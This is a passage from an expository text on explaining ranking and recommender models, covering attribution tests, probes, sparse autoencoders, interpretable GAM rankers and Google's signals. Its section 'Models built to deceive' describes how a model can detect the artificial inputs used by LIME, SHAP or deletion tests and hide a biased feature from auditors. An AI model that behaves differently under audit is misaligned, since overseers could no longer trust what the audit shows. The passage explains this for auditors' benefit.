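Møller and colleagues, who work with image classifiers, note that researchers usually replace hidden pixels with zeros in deletion tests and with a blurred image in insertion tests. If both tests used the same replacement, a perfect score on one would guarantee a perfect score on the other. They also trained a network to produce attributions that do well on these tests. The network did well on some other measures too, but a high score on a test is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the method was trained to do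 well on that test.

A third kind of test tries to reconstruct the model's ranking from the attributions. Chowdhury and colleagues multiply each document's feature values by the attributions, add up the results, and sort the documents by the total. They call the Kendall's tau between this order and the model's order "fidelity". They tested several methods on 250 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of Bing searches, using only the seven most important words in each attribution. The table gives some of their results. BM25 is a hand-written word-matching formula, BERT is a neural language model that others had trained to rank, and RankLIME is an earlier adaptation of LIME to whole rankings.

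| Method | BM25, top 10 | BERT, top 10 | BERT, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random attributions | 0.08 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| RankLIME | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| RankSHAP | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

If there are no ties, a fidelity of 0.63 means that about 82 percent of pairs are in the right order, and 0.39 means about 70 percent. Even the best method therefore gets almost a third of the pairs wrong when explaining BERT's ranking of 100 documents.

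Chowdhury and colleagues chose this measure, which scores attributions by how well they work as coefficients in a weighted sum, not by how well they divide up an effect. In the search example, the tau shares of 5/6 and 1/6 give A a total of 4.67 and B 5.17, so the reconstructed order is B, A, C, with a fidelity of only 1/3. The NDCG shares reproduce the correct order, though the totals for A and B are very close, at 0.631 and 0.630. Both sets of shares are exact Shapley values for the same model, so the difference in fidelity doesn't show that one set is more accurate.

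RankingSHAP's developers compared how closely several methods, not including RankSHAP, matched a reference ordering of the features, and RankingSHAP came closest. On the smaller dataset, it placed the three most important features an average of 0.1 places from their reference positions, compared with 1.2 for RankLIME and 2.7 for SHAP applied to individual scores. However, the reference ordering came from the same formula that RankingSHAP approximates, so the result mainly shows that RankingSHAP estimates its own target well.

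Chowdhury and colleagues also asked 30 people to order five passages using an attribution chart. Kendall's tau between their orders and BERT's was 0.56 with RankSHAP, 0.52 with RankingSHAP and 0.23 with random attributions. Chowdhury and colleagues report a 19.1 percent improvement over the strongest alternative, but 0.56 is about 8 percent higher than 0.52. The positive tau with random attributions suggests that people relied partly on their own sense of which passages mattered.

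### Reconstructing a ranking without the model

Researchers sometimes have only the final order and a few of the inputs. Yan, Shetiya and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses*, search for a weighted sum, plus extra points for members of hidden groups, that reproduces such an order. In their example, a university ranks eight applicants by twice their entrance-test score plus their SAT score, with 5 extra points for disadvantaged applicants.

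One applicant scores lower than another on both tests but still ranks above him. No weighted sum of the two scores with positive weights can produce that result, so an outsider could conclude that if the formula is a weighted sum, it must include something besides the scores. But the outsider couldn't recover the exact bonus, because with the same test weights, any bonus between 3.7 and 5.5 points gives the same order. Checking a proposed formula against the ranking can therefore rule it out but can't prove that the university used it.

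### Tests that contradict each other

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three accepted tests can reverse each other's verdicts on the same output. Their example is a model with four features that gives a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions on the following tests:

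- Infidelity measures how badly the attribution predicts the effect of removing one feature at a time, so lower is better.
- Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the two top-rated features remain, so lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when those two features are removed, so higher is better.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
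|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does better on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but keeping only its top two features produces a score of just 1. Because the features interact, removing them one at a time shows little about their effect in pairs.

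The proof needs only one example, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice. It covers attributions and selected sets of features for a single output of a fixed model. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" is ambiguous. It might mean that the listed features are enough to produce the score, or that the score depends on them, and each meaning requires a different test.

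The setting can narrow the choice of baseline. US lenders must give applicants the principal reasons for refusing credit, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with Shapley values. They use the profile of an approved applicant as the baseline, so each input's share measures how much it contributed to the gap between the refused applicant's score and the approved applicant's. A feed has no such obvious baseline.

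### Correlated features

Even with a single agreed test, an importance ranking may change when the model is retrained. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a list that ranks a model's features by overall importance. They call the list faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model relies more on the first. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce, and complete if it ranks every pair of features. They prove that no list can have all three properties if training can produce one model that relies more on the first of two correlated features and another that relies more on the second.

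In the toy feed from earlier, for example, two models fitted the log equally well, although the first used only past likes and the second used only views. Any single list of inputs ordered by importance would therefore be wrong about at least one of the models.

The proof is a few lines long, and the three independent researchers checked it by computer. The check confirms the logic but not that the assumption holds for any particular ranking system. The assumption is plausible for feeds, which use many related features. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found that importance rankings were unstable in 68 percent.

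Their estimate of how large the distortion can be is less reliable. For models built from successive decision trees, such as LambdaMART, a simplified theory predicts that the feature chosen first gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the feature it is correlated with, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, but they measured ratios from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

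As a remedy, they propose retraining the model about 25 times, averaging the attributions, and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. This requires a looser definition of faithfulness, because features reported as tied still differ within each individual model. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but a user who asks about her own feed wants to know about the one model that ranked it. The theorem doesn't prevent a company from publishing a faithful list for that model.

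### Models built to deceive

All of these methods assume that the model treats altered inputs as it treats real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model's owner can exploit this assumption. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike real data. The researchers trained a detector to recognise such inputs and built a classifier that used race to classify real records but a harmless feature to classify artificial ones. As a result, the explanations pointed to the harmless feature.

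A ranking model could use the same trick. When RankingSHAP hides the university, it gives every candidate in the list the same one, which a detector could easily detect. The model could then drop its penalty during the test. Insertion and deletion tests also use artificial inputs, so they might miss the penalty too. Changing one real university to another in an otherwise genuine application would be harder to detect.

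A model that was not designed to mislead auditors can also behave strangely on unrealistic inputs, because its training data contained none. An auditor should therefore choose replacement values that could occur together in real data, and confirm that the model being tested is the one that serves users.

### What an attribution can support

A well-supported claim about the search engine would be that, in this version and for this query, text has a 5/6 share in reproducing the order, measured by Kendall's tau with both baselines set to 1 and ties counted as 0. Anyone with the model can repeat that calculation. Saying that the search engine "cares most about text" claims much more, since it covers other queries and versions and leaves out the choices that produced the number.

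Attributions also help engineers decide what to investigate. An engineer can compute them for thousands of queries with the same settings, find the queries where a feature has an unusually large share, and run counterfactual tests on them. Comparing two models on the same queries can show that one relies on the university more than the other, even if both are equally accurate. Because the attributions in each comparison are computed the same way, the choice of baseline is less likely to explain the difference.

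People can understand the result only if they can understand the features. An applicant can understand a share for "meets the job requirements", but not a share for the seventeenth number in a user's embedding, because that number has no fixed meaning. For a model such as Phoenix, which uses a user's past actions, a researcher could instead treat each action as a feature and measure how the order changes without it. This could show that one like moved a cooking video from tenth place to second, but not whether the like had that effect because of the video's subject, its author or something else.

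## Reading the model's internal representations

To find out why liking one video raised another in the ranking, a researcher can examine the numbers the model computes between its inputs and its scores. The main methods support different claims. A probe can show that these numbers contain certain information, such as whether a video is about cooking. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a larger set of units, some of which people may be able to name. An intervention changes some of the numbers while the model runs to test whether they affect the ranking.

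### Probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a user's attribute from another model's internal numbers. It usually multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results. If it predicts the attribute well for users it wasn't trained on, the numbers contain information about that attribute.

Probes work even though individual numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning. In the earlier example, a rotation changed the user embedding (1, 1) to (1.41, 0) without changing any score. Suppose the sum of the two original numbers, 2, measures interest in comedy. After the rotation, a new probe can multiply the first number by 1.41, ignore the second and get 2 again.

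Probes can also find attributes that nobody gave the model. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, looked for political leaning in X's "Who to follow" suggestions. They didn't have X's embeddings, but they knew from its publications that the system compares users by taking the dot product of their embeddings. In France, 682 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded about 2.5 million suggestions between January 2023 and May 2024. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then used gradient descent to fit a 256-number embedding for each of 26,509 users, so that together the embeddings reproduced the suggestions as closely as possible.

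For each attribute, they looked for the direction in these embeddings that correlated with it most strongly:

| Attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Left–right position | 0.887 |
| Hostility to elites and institutions | 0.863 |
| Interest in news | 0.848 |
| Number of followers (as a percentile) | 0.730 |
| Age | 0.562 |
| Gender | 0.384 |

Of these users, 8,249 had left–right estimates. Fitting 256 coefficients to pure noise for that many users would produce a correlation of about 0.18, so chance can't explain the observed correlation of 0.887. Age and gender don't explain it either, since both correlated only weakly with political position.

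However, the result applies to a reconstruction of X's embeddings. Given one account that X suggested and one that it didn't, the reconstruction ranks the suggested account higher 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The political positions are also estimates, based partly on which politicians people follow. X's recommender uses follows too, so some of the correlation may come from this shared source. Even so, the suggestions contain political information, which matters because EU privacy law restricts processing data about political opinions without consent.

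Researchers who train their own recommender can examine its embeddings directly. *Discovering ideological structures in representation learning spaces in recommender systems* used data on what people shared on Twitter and found that some of the learned dimensions captured ideology. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, left–right position best explained two dimensions. Users at the extremes also tended to be more hostile to elites, so "left–right" was an incomplete name for these dimensions.

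A probe can also find information that hardly affects the ranking. Suppose a user has the embedding (3, 0.1), a suggested account has (2, −0.1), and the sign of the second number always matches whether someone is on the political left or right. A probe could predict political leaning perfectly, but the second numbers contribute only −0.01 to the score of 5.99.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the attributes that someone thought to test. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of attributes, because it learns to rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few units from a large set. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, use a version that works in three steps:

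$$z = W_{\text{enc}}^\top (x - b)$$

$$a = \text{TopK}(z)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b$$

Here $x$ is the original embedding. The first step subtracts a learned constant $b$ from $x$ and takes the dot product of the result with each unit's direction to get that unit's value. The second step keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to 0. The third step multiplies each active unit's output direction by the unit's value and adds the results to $b$ to produce a reconstruction, $\hat{x}$.

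Gradient descent sets the directions and the constant by minimising the loss

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \gamma L_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second gives units that never become active a way to learn something useful.

The earlier example of superposition stored three colours in two numbers, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an autoencoder has one unit for each colour, $b$ is 0 and $k$ is 1. For the embedding (0.9, 0.1), the units get values of 0.9, −0.36 and −0.54. Only the red unit stays active, so the reconstruction is (0.9, 0) and the squared error is 0.01. This autoencoder would lose one colour of an object that was both red and green, so $k$ has to be large enough for the concepts that occur together.

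Nothing in the loss refers to names or meanings. People have to name the units after training, and some units may not correspond to any concept they recognise.

### A film recommender, step by step

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) tested the method on GPTRec, a small transformer they trained on the MovieLens-20M collection of ratings to predict the next film in each user's history. The model received the order of the films but no titles, genres or descriptions. Internally, it represents each point in a user's history with 64 numbers.

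The researchers then ran other users' histories through the model and collected these numbers from the first of its three layers. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 units to reconstruct them, penalizing large activations (the values of the active units) instead of fixing $k$. On average, 102 units, or 5 percent, were active at a time. That is more than the 64 numbers they replaced, so the new description is easier to read only if people can name the units.

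To name the units, Klenitskiy and colleagues calculated how strongly each unit's activation correlated with each genre, then chose the best unit for each genre. The table gives some of the results:

| Genre | Correlation with its best unit | Share of the genre's examples in which the unit is active |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | 0.71 | 89% |
| Sci-Fi | 0.64 | 87% |
| Comedy | 0.44 | 55% |
| Drama | 0.32 | 37% |
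| Crime | 0.29 | 34% |

The average correlation across all genres was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the original 64 numbers. With 2,048 units to choose from, a good match is more likely by chance. But the average stayed about the same for any autoencoder with more than 256 units, so the number of choices is probably not the main reason for the improvement.

Klenitskiy and colleagues then altered a unit, a technique researchers call steering. They set the Sci-Fi unit to a chosen value, rebuilt the 64 numbers and ran the rest of the model's calculation. Before the change, one user's recommendations were mostly action films and thrillers. Setting the unit to 2 added several science-fiction films, and setting it to 5 made every recommended film science fiction, although many were also action films or thrillers.

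Another user's list consisted entirely of science fiction. Setting the unit to 0 removed only some of these films, so the unit was not solely responsible for them. Setting it to −2 removed them all, which shows the effect of a large decrease, but the unit's activation never falls below 0 in normal use. Setting it to 0 is therefore better evidence of what the unit normally contributes.

Across all test users, the share of science fiction rose steadily as the researchers raised the unit's value from −10 to 10. The other four genre units they tested behaved the same way.

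Replacing the original 64 numbers with their reconstruction lowered accuracy, measured by NDCG, from 0.100 to 0.098, even with no units altered. Setting a unit to a value between −2 and 2 usually lowered NDCG by less than 10 percent, but values above 5 or below −5 could lower it much more.

Klenitskiy and colleagues also trained a probe for each genre and used its direction to steer the recommendations. The probes matched the genres more closely than the autoencoder's units did, with an average correlation of 0.7, but steered about equally well, so a probe may be enough for an attribute that already has labels. The autoencoder also learned units for things outside the genre list, such as Japanese anime and *Star Wars* films.

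### Names that fit only part of a unit

Researchers often name a unit by looking at the examples that activate it most, but the name may not fit even those examples very well. In the 100 examples that most strongly activated the anime unit, only 58 percent of the activation fell on films originally in Japanese. For the *Star Wars* unit, 69 percent fell on films with "Star Wars" in the title. A unit can also be inactive on examples that fit its name, as the Drama unit is for 63 percent of drama examples.

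*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* applies an autoencoder with 50 units to a matrix factorisation model of Amazon fashion purchases. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, suggested a name for each unit based on the products that most activated it. It named one unit "women's apparel". That unit's products shared a category that people recognise, but they were more scattered in the recommender's embedding space than any other unit's, so the recommender didn't represent them as especially similar.

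The researchers then altered six units associated with women's products, which shifted the recommendations slightly in the expected direction. Multiplying the units' activations by 1.5 raised the share of women's products from 53 to 54 percent, and halving them lowered it to 52 percent. The test covered 50 users with 50 recommendations each, so a change of one percentage point is about 25 of 2,500 recommendations.

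A unit can also have a convincing name without being useful for steering. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) studied two recommenders, ELSA and MultVAE, which compress a user's history into an embedding and score items from it. They labelled the autoencoders' units with tags users had given films, such as "Quentin Tarantino" and "love story". By one measure, MultVAE's tags were concentrated on fewer units than ELSA's, which suggests clearer names.

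Mildly boosting the unit that best represented a tag moved ELSA's recommendations towards films with that tag. The same method failed for MultVAE, because many tags shared the same best unit. Choosing the unit most specific to each tag helped, but MultVAE still did worse than ELSA. After matching a unit to a tag, researchers therefore still have to test how the unit affects recommendations.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

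A description based on a sparse autoencoder covers only the part of the model's internal representations that the autoencoder can reconstruct. The next table shows how much of the original NDCG remained when researchers replaced the representations with their reconstructions, without altering any units.

| Study | Recommender and data | NDCG kept |
|---|---|---|
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | GPTRec, films | 98% |
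| Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) | SASRec, films | 99.8% |
| Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) | SASRec, restaurants | 97.5% |
| Spišák and colleagues | ELSA, films, up to 32 active units | 94% |
| Spišák and colleagues | ELSA, films, up to 8 active units | 87% |

A description with fewer active units is shorter but leaves out more of what the recommender uses. For MultVAE, Spišák and colleagues found it hard to get any sparse reconstruction without losing accuracy.

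Individual lists can also change while the average stays nearly the same. In the Amazon study, two types of autoencoder trained on the same embeddings had similar accuracy, but their top-10 lists shared only 87.5 percent of items on average, so at least one must have changed some of the original model's recommendations.

### Comparing an intervention with arbitrary changes

Even if altering a unit changes the recommendations as expected, altering other units might have had the same effect. Ahmadov and Mansoury tested this possibility in a study of popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular. They used SASRec, a transformer that predicts the next item in a user's history.

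To find units related to popularity, they created two groups of artificial users, one with histories drawn only from the most popular 10 percent of items and the other only from the least popular 10 percent. They compared each unit's activations for the two groups using Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the averages divided by a typical standard deviation. For example, averages of 3 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1 give $d = 2$. They then lowered the activations of units that responded to popular items and raised those of units that responded to unpopular ones.

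They compared this with adding random noise to the same units and with making equally large changes to randomly chosen units. They limited the loss of NDCG to 10 percent. The table shows the share of the catalogue that appeared in recommendations at least five times when they altered units with $d$ above 1 or below −1.

| Data | Targeted changes | Random noise | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 56.5% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
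| Beers | 29.4% | 21.3% | 24.1% |
| Restaurants | 35.9% | 33.7% | 34.0% |

The targeted changes worked best in every row, which is good evidence that the chosen units have a specific connection to popularity. The advantage was small for restaurants, and it disappeared in a test limited to units with $d$ above 1.5 or below −1.5, where random units did slightly better (34.5 percent compared with 34.1).

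Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025) tested an earlier version of the method in *Opening the Black Box*. On film data, targeted changes to 2,048 of the 4,096 units raised the share of recommendations that went to less popular films from 49.2 to 53.5 percent. Random noise raised it to 54.4 percent, though with a larger loss of accuracy. When all 4,096 units were altered, targeted changes raised the share to 62.4 percent and noise raised it to 54.9 percent. Without the noise comparison, the gain from changing 2,048 units would have looked like clear evidence that the choice of units mattered.

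### A text ranker that resembles BM25

Interventions can also show how several parts of a model work together. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, studied a cross-encoder, a transformer that reads a query and a document together and outputs a relevance score. They asked whether it had learned something like BM25, the hand-written word-matching formula:

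$$\text{score}(q, d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1 + 1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

For each query word $t$, the formula uses $f(t,d)$, the number of times the word occurs in the document. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives more weight to words that occur in fewer documents. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control how much repetition and document length matter. With $k_1 = 0.5$ and a document of average length, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence of a word, 1.2 for two and 1.29 for three, so each repetition adds less than the one before.

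Lu and colleagues relied on a form of activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another. The basic method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a document such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" and record its internal numbers.
2. Run it again with an extra "Quebec" at the end of the document.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one component's numbers with those from the second.
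4. Measure how far the score moves towards that of the second run.

If the score rises, that component carries information about the extra word. Lu and colleagues used a stricter version, path patching, which holds other components fixed to isolate the direct route between two parts of the model.

The researchers looked at attention heads, components that let the representation of one word draw on those of other words. These are different from the output heads that predict likes or replies. In early and middle layers, 13 attention heads matched query words with identical or similar words in the document. Four heads in a later layer then collected this information for the final score. These four heads responded almost identically whether the researchers added an exact query word or a related one, such as "Toronto" for "Quebec".

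*MechIR (2025)* presents software for such experiments and reports that several attention heads in a cross-encoder respond consistently when researchers add query words. The strongest responses were mostly in the final layers.

To find how the model represents word importance, Lu and colleagues examined the embeddings it assigns to words before its first layer. The main direction of variation in these embeddings had a correlation of −0.71 with IDF. This correlation shows only that the information is present, so they tested whether the model uses it by editing the embedding of "computer" along that direction. Making the word more important raised the score of a document that repeated it, and making it less important generally lowered the score, so the model does use this information when it scores documents.

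Finally, they built a simplified formula from the matching heads' activity and the stored word importance, and fitted it to the model's scores on 12 collections of documents. The table gives averages across groups of queries of different lengths.

| Method | Correlation with the cross-encoder's scores | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 1 | 0.51 |
| Simplified formula | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

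The simplified formula follows the cross-encoder's scores much more closely than BM25 does. Its correlation of 0.83 means that it accounts for roughly 70 percent of the variation in those scores. Lu and colleagues also report that it reaches about 88 percent of the model's NDCG, but this is weaker evidence that the formula is faithful, because two methods can rank documents about equally well for different reasons. BM25 has a higher NDCG than the cross-encoder in this test, even though its scores are much less similar to the model's.

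The missing 30 percent may come from unexamined components, from interactions that a simple formula can't capture, or from knowledge the model acquired before it learned to rank. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that other word-matching formulas use similar ingredients. The evidence supports the claim that this cross-encoder contains a mechanism similar to BM25, but not that BM25 fully explains its rankings.

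### From research models to production systems

An autoencoder's units may change from one training run to the next because training starts from random values. Unit 512 in one run has no particular connection to unit 512 in another, and a concept might reappear under a different number or not at all. Klenitskiy and colleagues averaged their genre correlations over five runs because the results fluctuated, but an average doesn't show whether the *Star Wars* unit appeared in every run. To find out, researchers could train several autoencoders on the same model and count how many units have a close match in every run.

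Retraining the recommender also changes its embeddings. An autoencoder trained on the old version would then match its concepts to the wrong directions, unless engineers align the new embeddings with the old ones, as Zielnicki and Hsiao did at Netflix.

Production systems such as Meta's are also much larger than the recommenders in these studies. GPTRec uses 64 numbers to represent a point in a user's history, and the largest dataset that Spišák and colleagues used contains about 571,000 users and 41,000 songs. Methods that work on a small model may still work on a large one, but someone has to test them on large models.

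Steering would also have a less direct effect in a feed. The researchers sorted films by GPTRec's output alone, but a feed's order also depends on scoring weights and written rules. Steering a feed's ranking model couldn't add a science-fiction film that the retrieval stage had not selected.

A company can run these tests on its own models, but outsiders need access to the learned parameters. X published a small Phoenix model, so researchers could probe it for political leaning without first reconstructing the embeddings, though the result might not hold for X's production model.

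## Ranking models built to be readable

Feature attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders all start from a trained model that nobody can read. Engineers can instead restrict a model before they train it, so that people can draw the result on paper and work out any score from the drawing. The drawing is a faithful description because it shows the whole calculation. However, the restrictions may stop the model from learning something useful.

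### One curve per feature

A generalised additive model, or GAM, computes one number from each feature and adds the numbers up:

$$\text{score} = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Statisticians have used GAMs since the 1980s. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues at Google adapted them to ranking in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models* (2020). Each $f$ in their model is a small neural network that receives only one feature. On public data, each network had layers of 16 and 8 units, which makes 177 learned parameters. Nobody has to read these parameters, because anyone can plot a function of one number as a curve that shows everything the network does.

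Here is a hotel search with invented curves:

| Feature | Curve | Hotel A | Hotel B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 2 points up to $80, then a straight fall to 0.5 at $200 | $120: 1.5 | $80: 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Distance from the centre | 1.5 points at 0 km, then a straight fall to 0 at 5 km | 1 km: 1.2 | 4 km: 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Guest rating | 0 points at 3, then a straight rise to 2 at 5 | 4.0: 1.0 | 4.5: 1.5 | +0.5 |
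| Total | | 3.7 | 3.8 | +0.1 |

Hotel B comes first because its price and rating together outweigh its distance. The last column explains the order completely, and calculating it doesn't require choosing a baseline. Readers can also use the curves to answer counterfactual questions. For example, Hotel A would take first place if its price fell below $112, while Hotel B would gain nothing by charging less than $80.

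A feature with a tall curve isn't always important. Zhuang and colleagues measured importance by shuffling a feature's values among the items in each list and recording how far NDCG fell. When they trained the model with a ranking loss, features with taller curves tended to matter more, but height was a poor guide to importance when they trained it to predict each item's relevance grade separately. A bump in a curve may also be noise. According to *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), measuring the uncertainty of such curves normally requires refitting the model on many resampled copies of the data. The paper proposes a method that needs less computation.

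Some features, such as the user's region, are the same for every candidate. Adding a curve for region would raise all the scores equally and leave the order unchanged. Zhuang and colleagues therefore let these context features, $q$, set a multiplier for each curve:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j w_j(q)\, f_j(x_j)$$

If one region's multipliers were 0.5 for distance and 0.25 for price and rating, hotel A would score 1.225 and B 1.025, so A would come first. Gradient descent learns these multipliers, but people can still print them as a table. On logs from the Chrome Web Store, the multipliers raised NDCG for the top five items from 34.9 to 39.9 (on a scale of 0 to 100). That model had 15 item features and three context features, far fewer than in a feed that uses each person's history of likes and replies.

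Zhuang and colleagues also replaced each curve with a few straight segments, which made scoring about 17 to 23 times faster. On WEB30K, a Microsoft collection of search queries, NDCG fell from 45.1 to 44.2 for the top ten results, but from 44.3 to 41.6 for the first result. The segments fitted worst where there was little data, which may include some of the highest-ranked documents. A company that published the simplified curves while running the original ones would be publishing an approximation of its model.

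### Adding pairs of features

Suppose travellers prefer city hotels near the centre but beach resorts far from it. No GAM of the form above can learn this, because the same distance curve would have to be higher at "near" to rank a near city hotel above a far one, and higher at "far" to rank a far resort above a near one. The model needs a term $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ that depends on distance and hotel type together. People can read such a term as a heatmap, a grid whose colours show how many points each combination adds.

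Some interactions need no extra term. The search engine in the attribution example multiplied text by clicks, but sorting by log(text) + log(clicks) gives the same order, and that sum is a GAM.

Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues (2022), in *ILMART*, added pairs to a restricted version of LambdaMART, the ranking method built from decision trees. Training has three stages:

1. Build trees that each use only one feature, until accuracy on held-out data stops improving. The trees for a feature add up to its curve.
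2. Build small trees that each use two of the features chosen in the first stage, until they have used a set number of different pairs. Keep the list of pairs and discard the trees.
3. Build new trees restricted to those pairs, and add them to the curves.

On WEB30K, one of the resulting heatmaps combines the number of clicks on a page with the number of clicks the page got for the same query, and adds the most points when both are high.

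Pair terms bring back a problem that embeddings have. Moving the whole price curve into a heatmap of price and distance leaves every score unchanged but makes the price curve flat. A reader who looked only at the curve would conclude that price didn't matter. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) describes a remedy, the functional ANOVA decomposition, which fixes how much of the score belongs to each single feature and how much to the pair. Heatmaps can also have complicated shapes. *BAM* (2026) calls models with such terms hard to interpret intuitively and restricts each pair's term to an ellipse.

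### The cost in accuracy

In 2020 the cost was clear. On WEB30K, the GAM built by Zhuang and colleagues reached an NDCG of 45.1 for the top ten, compared with 47.3 for an unrestricted neural network. Lucchese and colleagues then compared the same kind of GAM with ILMART on three public datasets:

| Dataset | Neural GAM | ILMART, single features | ILMART with pairs | Size of the model with pairs |
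|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEB30K | 45.73 | 47.05 | 49.55 | 79 curves, 46 heatmaps |
| Yahoo | 75.07 | 77.21 | 77.57 | 153 curves, 48 heatmaps |
| Istella-S | 69.18 | 72.36 | 74.04 | 106 curves, 50 heatmaps |

An unrestricted LambdaMART model scored close to 52 on WEB30K, so adding the pairs closed about half of the gap left by the curves alone. The first few pairs raised the score most.

The gap may have closed since then. *Explainable, effective, and efficient learning-to-rank models using ILMART* (Nardini, Perego and Veneri, 2025) reports that ILMART matches unrestricted LambdaMART when it uses slightly more curves and heatmaps. The more accurate model therefore has a longer description to read.

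These results apply to datasets in which someone had already turned each page into numbers, such as word-match scores and click counts. Yahoo never disclosed what its roughly 700 features mean. Anyone can plot the 153 curves of an ILMART model trained on these features, but outsiders can't tell what the plotted features represent.

### Google's hand-crafted signals

Court exhibits from the US antitrust case over Google Search describe readable parts of a much larger system. One exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), contains notes from a conversation with Hyung-Jin Kim, who worked on several of Google's ranking signals (features, or scores built from features). According to the notes, apart from RankBrain and DeepRank, which use language models, almost every signal is "hand-crafted", so engineers can analyse and adjust it.

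To make such a signal, engineers look at the data, choose a function such as a sigmoid, and work out its threshold. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - m)/s}}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint, where the curve reaches 0.5, and $s$ controls how gradually it rises. One of Google's basic signals is how long users stayed on a page before they returned to the search results. With an invented midpoint of 30 seconds and $s = 10$, a stay of 10 seconds scores 0.12, 30 seconds scores 0.5 and 50 seconds scores 0.88. If the engineers thought these scores were too high, they could move the midpoint to 40 seconds, and a stay of 30 seconds would score 0.27.

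In the extreme case, Google's engineers pick the midpoint themselves after looking at the data. For most signals, they run a regression on page content, clicks and ratings by human judges. Data therefore helps set the numbers in most "hand-crafted" signals, as it does in a neural network, but with these signals people choose the shape of the curve and can see what changing a number will do. Kim's reason for working this way was that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix".

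*January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice's notes of an earlier call, describes how Google combines more than 100 raw signals into top-level signals by adding up multiples of their logarithms. Google designs each signal so that raising it always pushes the ranking in the same direction. Engineers can see each result's top-level signals and total score in an internal debugging window and compare any two results signal by signal, much as in the last column of the hotel table.

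Nayak also described learned components such as RankEmbed, which turns queries and pages into embeddings and compares them with a dot product. Google found that it could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled traditional signals, and that combining both kinds of signal gave better results. Kim mentioned a related system, eDeepRank, which is meant to make signals based on language models more transparent, but he knew little about its details.

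"Almost every signal" refers to the number of signals, not their influence. Two learned signals among a hundred could still determine the order of many results. The notes also describe the system in early 2025, when, according to Nayak, Google was rethinking its search technology from the ground up and giving language models a larger role.

The notes give only Google's side. The other people on both calls were Google's lawyers, expert and consultants, and the court was considering whether to make Google share search data with competitors. In the notes, Kim repeatedly warns that competitors could use such data to copy the curves and thresholds that Google had worked hard to find. Kim also presents hand-crafting as an advantage over Microsoft, and calls Microsoft's machine-learned functions hard to fix. Testimony supports some of the description. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking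 signals* quotes former Google employee Eric Lehman's testimony that the click signal Navboost is "just a big table" of clicks for each query and page, not a machine-learning system.

Google's engineers can read these curves, but the public can't. Kim noted that leaked Google documents named some components without giving their curves or thresholds. A readable model removes the mismatch of scale that Burrell described, but only for people allowed to see it.

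### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should build readable models for important decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. An explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, a person affected by a decision can't tell whether hers is among the other 10 percent.

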